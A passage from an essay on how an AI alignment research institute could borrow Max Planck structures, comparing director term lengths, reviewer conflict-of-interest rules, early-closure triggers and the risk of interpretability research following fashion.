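| Time between closures | 5.5 years | 1.75 years |
| Departments under two years old | 9% | 29% |
| Departments under three years old | 14% | 43% |
| Time from the first closure to the fourth | 16.5 years | 5.25 years |
| New directors needed per decade | 1.8 | 5.7 |
| Reviews per decade | 3.3 | 10 |

On Max Planck timing, the institute would have no department under three years old 45% of the time. On the faster timetable, it would always have at least one and usually two, and someone with a good new idea would never wait more than 21 months for a post to come free.

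Replacing departments this quickly reduces the amount of research they do. Suppose each post stands empty for a year between directors, and a department works at half strength for its first two years while it hires and for its last year while people leave. A seven-year department then does 5.5 years of full-strength work in an eight-year cycle, or 69%. A 22-year department does 20.5 years of full-strength work in a 23-year cycle, or 89%. Together, the four departments do the work of 2.75 full-strength departments on the faster timetable and almost 3.6 on the slower one.

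To match the slower timetable, each year of work on the faster one has to be worth about 30% more. That is plausible if directors would otherwise spend a decade on outdated questions, but much less plausible if they would change topic on their own, as the DeepMind team did. How well directors adapt on their own matters more here than the exact length of the term.

Recruiting directors would be the most obvious strain. The institute would need to hire nearly six per decade instead of two, in a small field where AI companies also compete for the best people. If each search took two years, one would nearly always be under way.

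A seven-year limit may deter candidates less in alignment research than in physics, because people in the field already move often. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes leaving a major funder of AI safety work after just under seven years. Seven years of secure funding could look generous to candidates whose alternative is a company that may change its research priorities within a year.

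Long projects would suffer more. A doctoral student who needs four years would have to start by the end of the director's third year to finish in the same department. A theorist with a ten-year problem would probably not apply, or would choose a smaller problem. The institute could protect some long projects by giving the theory department 14 years and the other three departments seven. It would then need five new directors per decade, and on average 38% of its departments would still be under three years old.

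Staff would have little security, because the institute could hardly offer permanent posts in a department that closes after seven years. It could employ engineers centrally, since every department needs people who can train and run models. Researchers would still have to move, and the months around each closure would be unproductive. MIRI is an example of how a large change can disrupt work. A member of its communications team, replying to a post by Roko, wrote that changing direction was much of the reason 2024 looked quieter than 2023. A reader of the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* wondered whether people hired for their technical knowledge could do policy work at all.

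Switching between alignment methods is much easier on staff than that. Someone who can train a sparse autoencoder can very quickly learn to train a linear probe. This is another reason to let a department change methods without closing it.

Reviewers could check a department every year but make a full visit only once in its seven-year term. A three-day visit by ten reviewers takes 30 working days, so six visits would take 180. A full visit in the fourth year, plus a one-day check by three reviewers in each of the other five review years, would take 45. In the short checks, reviewers could look only at whether the department had run the tests it promised and what it found.

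### Who could serve on the board

The Max Planck conflict-of-interest rules would be hard to apply in a field as small as alignment research, because joint papers from the previous six years call for a case-by-case decision. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) has more than twenty authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, Harvard, MIT and other organisations, which makes more than 200 pairs of co-authors. Until January 2031, anyone in this group proposed as a reviewer of another member's work would need such a decision. The Max Planck Society also lists serving together on committees or in scientific networks as a possible conflict, which would cover many of the remaining researchers.

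The pool of specialists is small. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people work full time on the approach that Nanda's team adopted. If there are 60, half of them work for AI companies, and half of the rest have recently published with someone at the institute, then 15 remain. That is enough to fill one board, but not to replace a third of its members at every visit.

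A board for the whole of mechanistic interpretability would be easier to fill. According to the podcast host Robert Wiblin, the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. With 300 people, the same assumptions leave 75. The institute should also treat a survey with twenty authors as a much weaker tie than an experiment that two people ran together, because many of the survey's coauthors will have worked with only a few of the others.

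Company researchers are a harder case, because they often know the most. They can study models that their employers have not released. testingthewaters, for example, pointed out that nobody outside the companies can tell whether some promising new interpretability results apply to the companies' unpublished model designs. But an AI company may prefer cheap tools that it can use soon, may dislike research that makes its models look unsafe, and may want to hire the institute's staff. Former employees may also still own shares.

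Deciding case by case on financial interests seems too lenient for alignment research. Anyone who works for an AI company or owns a stake in one could give the board evidence and answer its questions, but should not vote.

Even this rule would need constant checking because people change employers quickly. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) announced a move to the nonprofit METR. Carlsmith moved in the other direction, from a funder to a company. An acquisition can also change the employer of everyone at an organisation. In November 2026 The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* described talks in which OpenAI considered buying or partnering with Goodfire, an interpretability start-up. A purchase could make a board member from Goodfire, independent when appointed, an OpenAI employee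 by the next visit.

An alignment institute would need to ask reviewers whether they are discussing jobs with AI companies, as well as whether they are about to join the institute itself. A waiting period after someone leaves a company is less attractive, because people who have just left may know more than other outsiders and feel freer to criticise. A two-year wait would keep Benton off a board until August 2028. It would be enough to stop such people from judging work that overlaps with their old team's.

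A board of nine could have three alignment researchers from universities or nonprofits, three scientists from neighbouring fields such as statistics, neuroscience and computer security, and two people who use the results, such as testers of AI systems. The ninth member should favour a competing approach, although this counts as a possible conflict of interest under the Max Planck rules. Only three or four of the nine would have to come from the small pool of specialists.

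### What should trigger an early closure

The history of sparse autoencoders suggests that a useful test is to compare a new method with a simple one on a task that matters. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) describes several tasks on which the autoencoders looked promising at first, such as spotting poor-quality data, but simple methods did about as well. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026), the autoencoders recovered only 9% of the true features in an artificial case where those features were known. A director can agree to tests like these before the work begins, and the results don't depend on whether a reviewer likes the approach.

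A failed test is a poor reason to ban a method. Nanda found that sparse autoencoders were bad at detecting a concept he already had in mind but good at suggesting explanations he had not thought of. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) describes sparse autoencoders as a valuable tool and presents a new version. An institute that had ended all such work in 2025 would have lost both the tool and the new version. After a failed test, the method should stop being the department's main line of work, and the director should have the chance to try another approach to the same question.

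Closing a whole department before its term ends would need stronger justification. The clearest case is when AI companies have taken up the department's question with far more money. ARIA cancelled a competition for a similar reason, because it expected commercial models to do the job. Closure could also be justified if developers change how they build AI so much that the question no longer matters. Otherwise, a department should close early only if it has failed its own tests twice and its director has offered no convincing new plan. A fall in citations should not count as a reason, nor should other groups having moved on.

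Closure requires two failures because reviewers make mistakes. Suppose they wrongly fail a good department 10% of the time. If one failure were enough for closure, 47% of good departments would close within their first six yearly reviews (1 − 0.9⁶). If closure took two failures in a row, about 5% would.

The second rule is slower to close bad departments. If reviewers recognise a bad department 70% of the time, they would close it after 1.4 years on average under the first rule and after about 3.5 under the second, ignoring the end of the term. The longer time is half of a seven-year directorship, but closing nearly half of the good departments by mistake would be much worse. These figures are also based on the assumption that the two reviews are independent. The same reviewers would probably repeat their mistake, so different people should carry out the second review.

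The reviewers should report whether the agreed conditions hold but should not make the final decision, because closing a department could free money for their own part of the field. A small group of trustees who have no research groups of their own, and who mostly come from outside the AI industry, could then decide within three months.

The trustees could respond in steps. Even after a clearly negative judgement, the Max Planck Society normally cuts a budget by no more than 25%. A similar cut would make sense after the first failure, with the money going to a new approach in the same department. After the second failure, the department should close unless the trustees vote to keep it, whereas a Max Planck department carries on by default. Junior staff should keep their pay until their contracts end, partly because they did not choose the agenda and partly because trustees will hesitate to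 close a department if thirty people would lose their jobs at once.

### Keeping reviewers from imposing fashion

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both moved towards short-term, practical interpretability within about a year of each other. A board of experts appointed in 2026 would probably advise an independent institute to do the same. That advice might be right for a company, but if every group took it, hardly anyone would be left to work on the harder problem of fully understanding models.

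*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticizes the new approach for requiring interpretability to beat methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs. It argues that work then survives if it passes that test, whether or not it explains anything. This is a fair objection to using one kind of test for everything. Nanda answers that researchers fool themselves very easily without tests. His team leaves room for curiosity but aims to check after two weeks whether an idea has led to anything testable. Two weeks is far too short for a department, but a similar check could work after a year or two.

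It could help if reviewers judged a department by the tests it chose and said separately whether those tests were too easy. Reviewers who want the institute to drop a line of work should write down what they would fund instead and what they expect the replacement to achieve in three years. The next board can then compare those forecasts with what happened, and see whether any reviewer always recommends whatever became popular the year before.

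The board should also find out how many other groups would continue the work if the institute stopped. The field loses little from closing a department if forty people elsewhere are doing the same thing. If nobody else is, the department may be hopeless, or it may be the only place where a neglected idea can survive. For this reason, the trustees could protect one of the four departments from early closure, and the theory department would be the natural choice because it has a longer term.

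### The case for leaving unfashionable work alone

The study of single neurons is the best recent example of an abandoned approach that came back. Around 2020, researchers examined InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, neuron by neuron and found one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. They took this and similar cases as signs that networks mix unrelated concepts, and much of the field later turned to sparse autoencoders to separate those concepts.

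In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that he and others misread the evidence. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he now thinks the famous neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share. When he retrained the network with ordinary improvements to its design, at least 99% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. He estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in Qwen3-32B, a modern language model, have one main function. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could explain only about 1.7% of the neurons it studied.

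Other experts are unconvinced. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. But if Cammarata is right, much of the field neglected a good approach for about three years, and a director with a secure budget could have continued with it.

Two details weaken this argument for long directorships. Cammarata's results depend partly on newer models and better tools, so a department that had kept studying neurons from 2023 might have made little progress for some time. He also did the work at a start-up, without anything like a Max Planck directorship. In a field with many kinds of employer, one organisation can take up an idea that another has dropped.

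Potts makes a more general case for patience in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He argues that even people who would rather improve models now than look for deeper theories should hope that someone else is looking. His doubts about Cammarata's essay show that one can support long-term theory without believing each new claim. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an OpenAI researcher argues that full understanding is still worth pursuing and points to steady progress in finding simpler and more accurate descriptions of how networks work.

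One reader of Nanda's post argued that nobody can say in advance how the most important discoveries will be useful, and that Newton and Darwin could not have done so. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small steps. Each is probably right about some kinds of research, and an institute with four departments can try both approaches.

How long an alignment department should wait for results depends partly on how soon events could make its research obsolete. Benton expects that AI agents smarter than any human may exist within the next couple of years. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that events make a piece of research obsolete before anyone can use it. A result due in ten years then has an 11% chance of arriving in time, while one due in two years has a 64% chance, so the slower result would have to be about six times as valuable to have the same expected value.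 If the yearly chance is 5%, it would have to be only 1.5 times as valuable. People who disagree about these odds will disagree about how long a department should last, even if they agree about Max Planck institutes.
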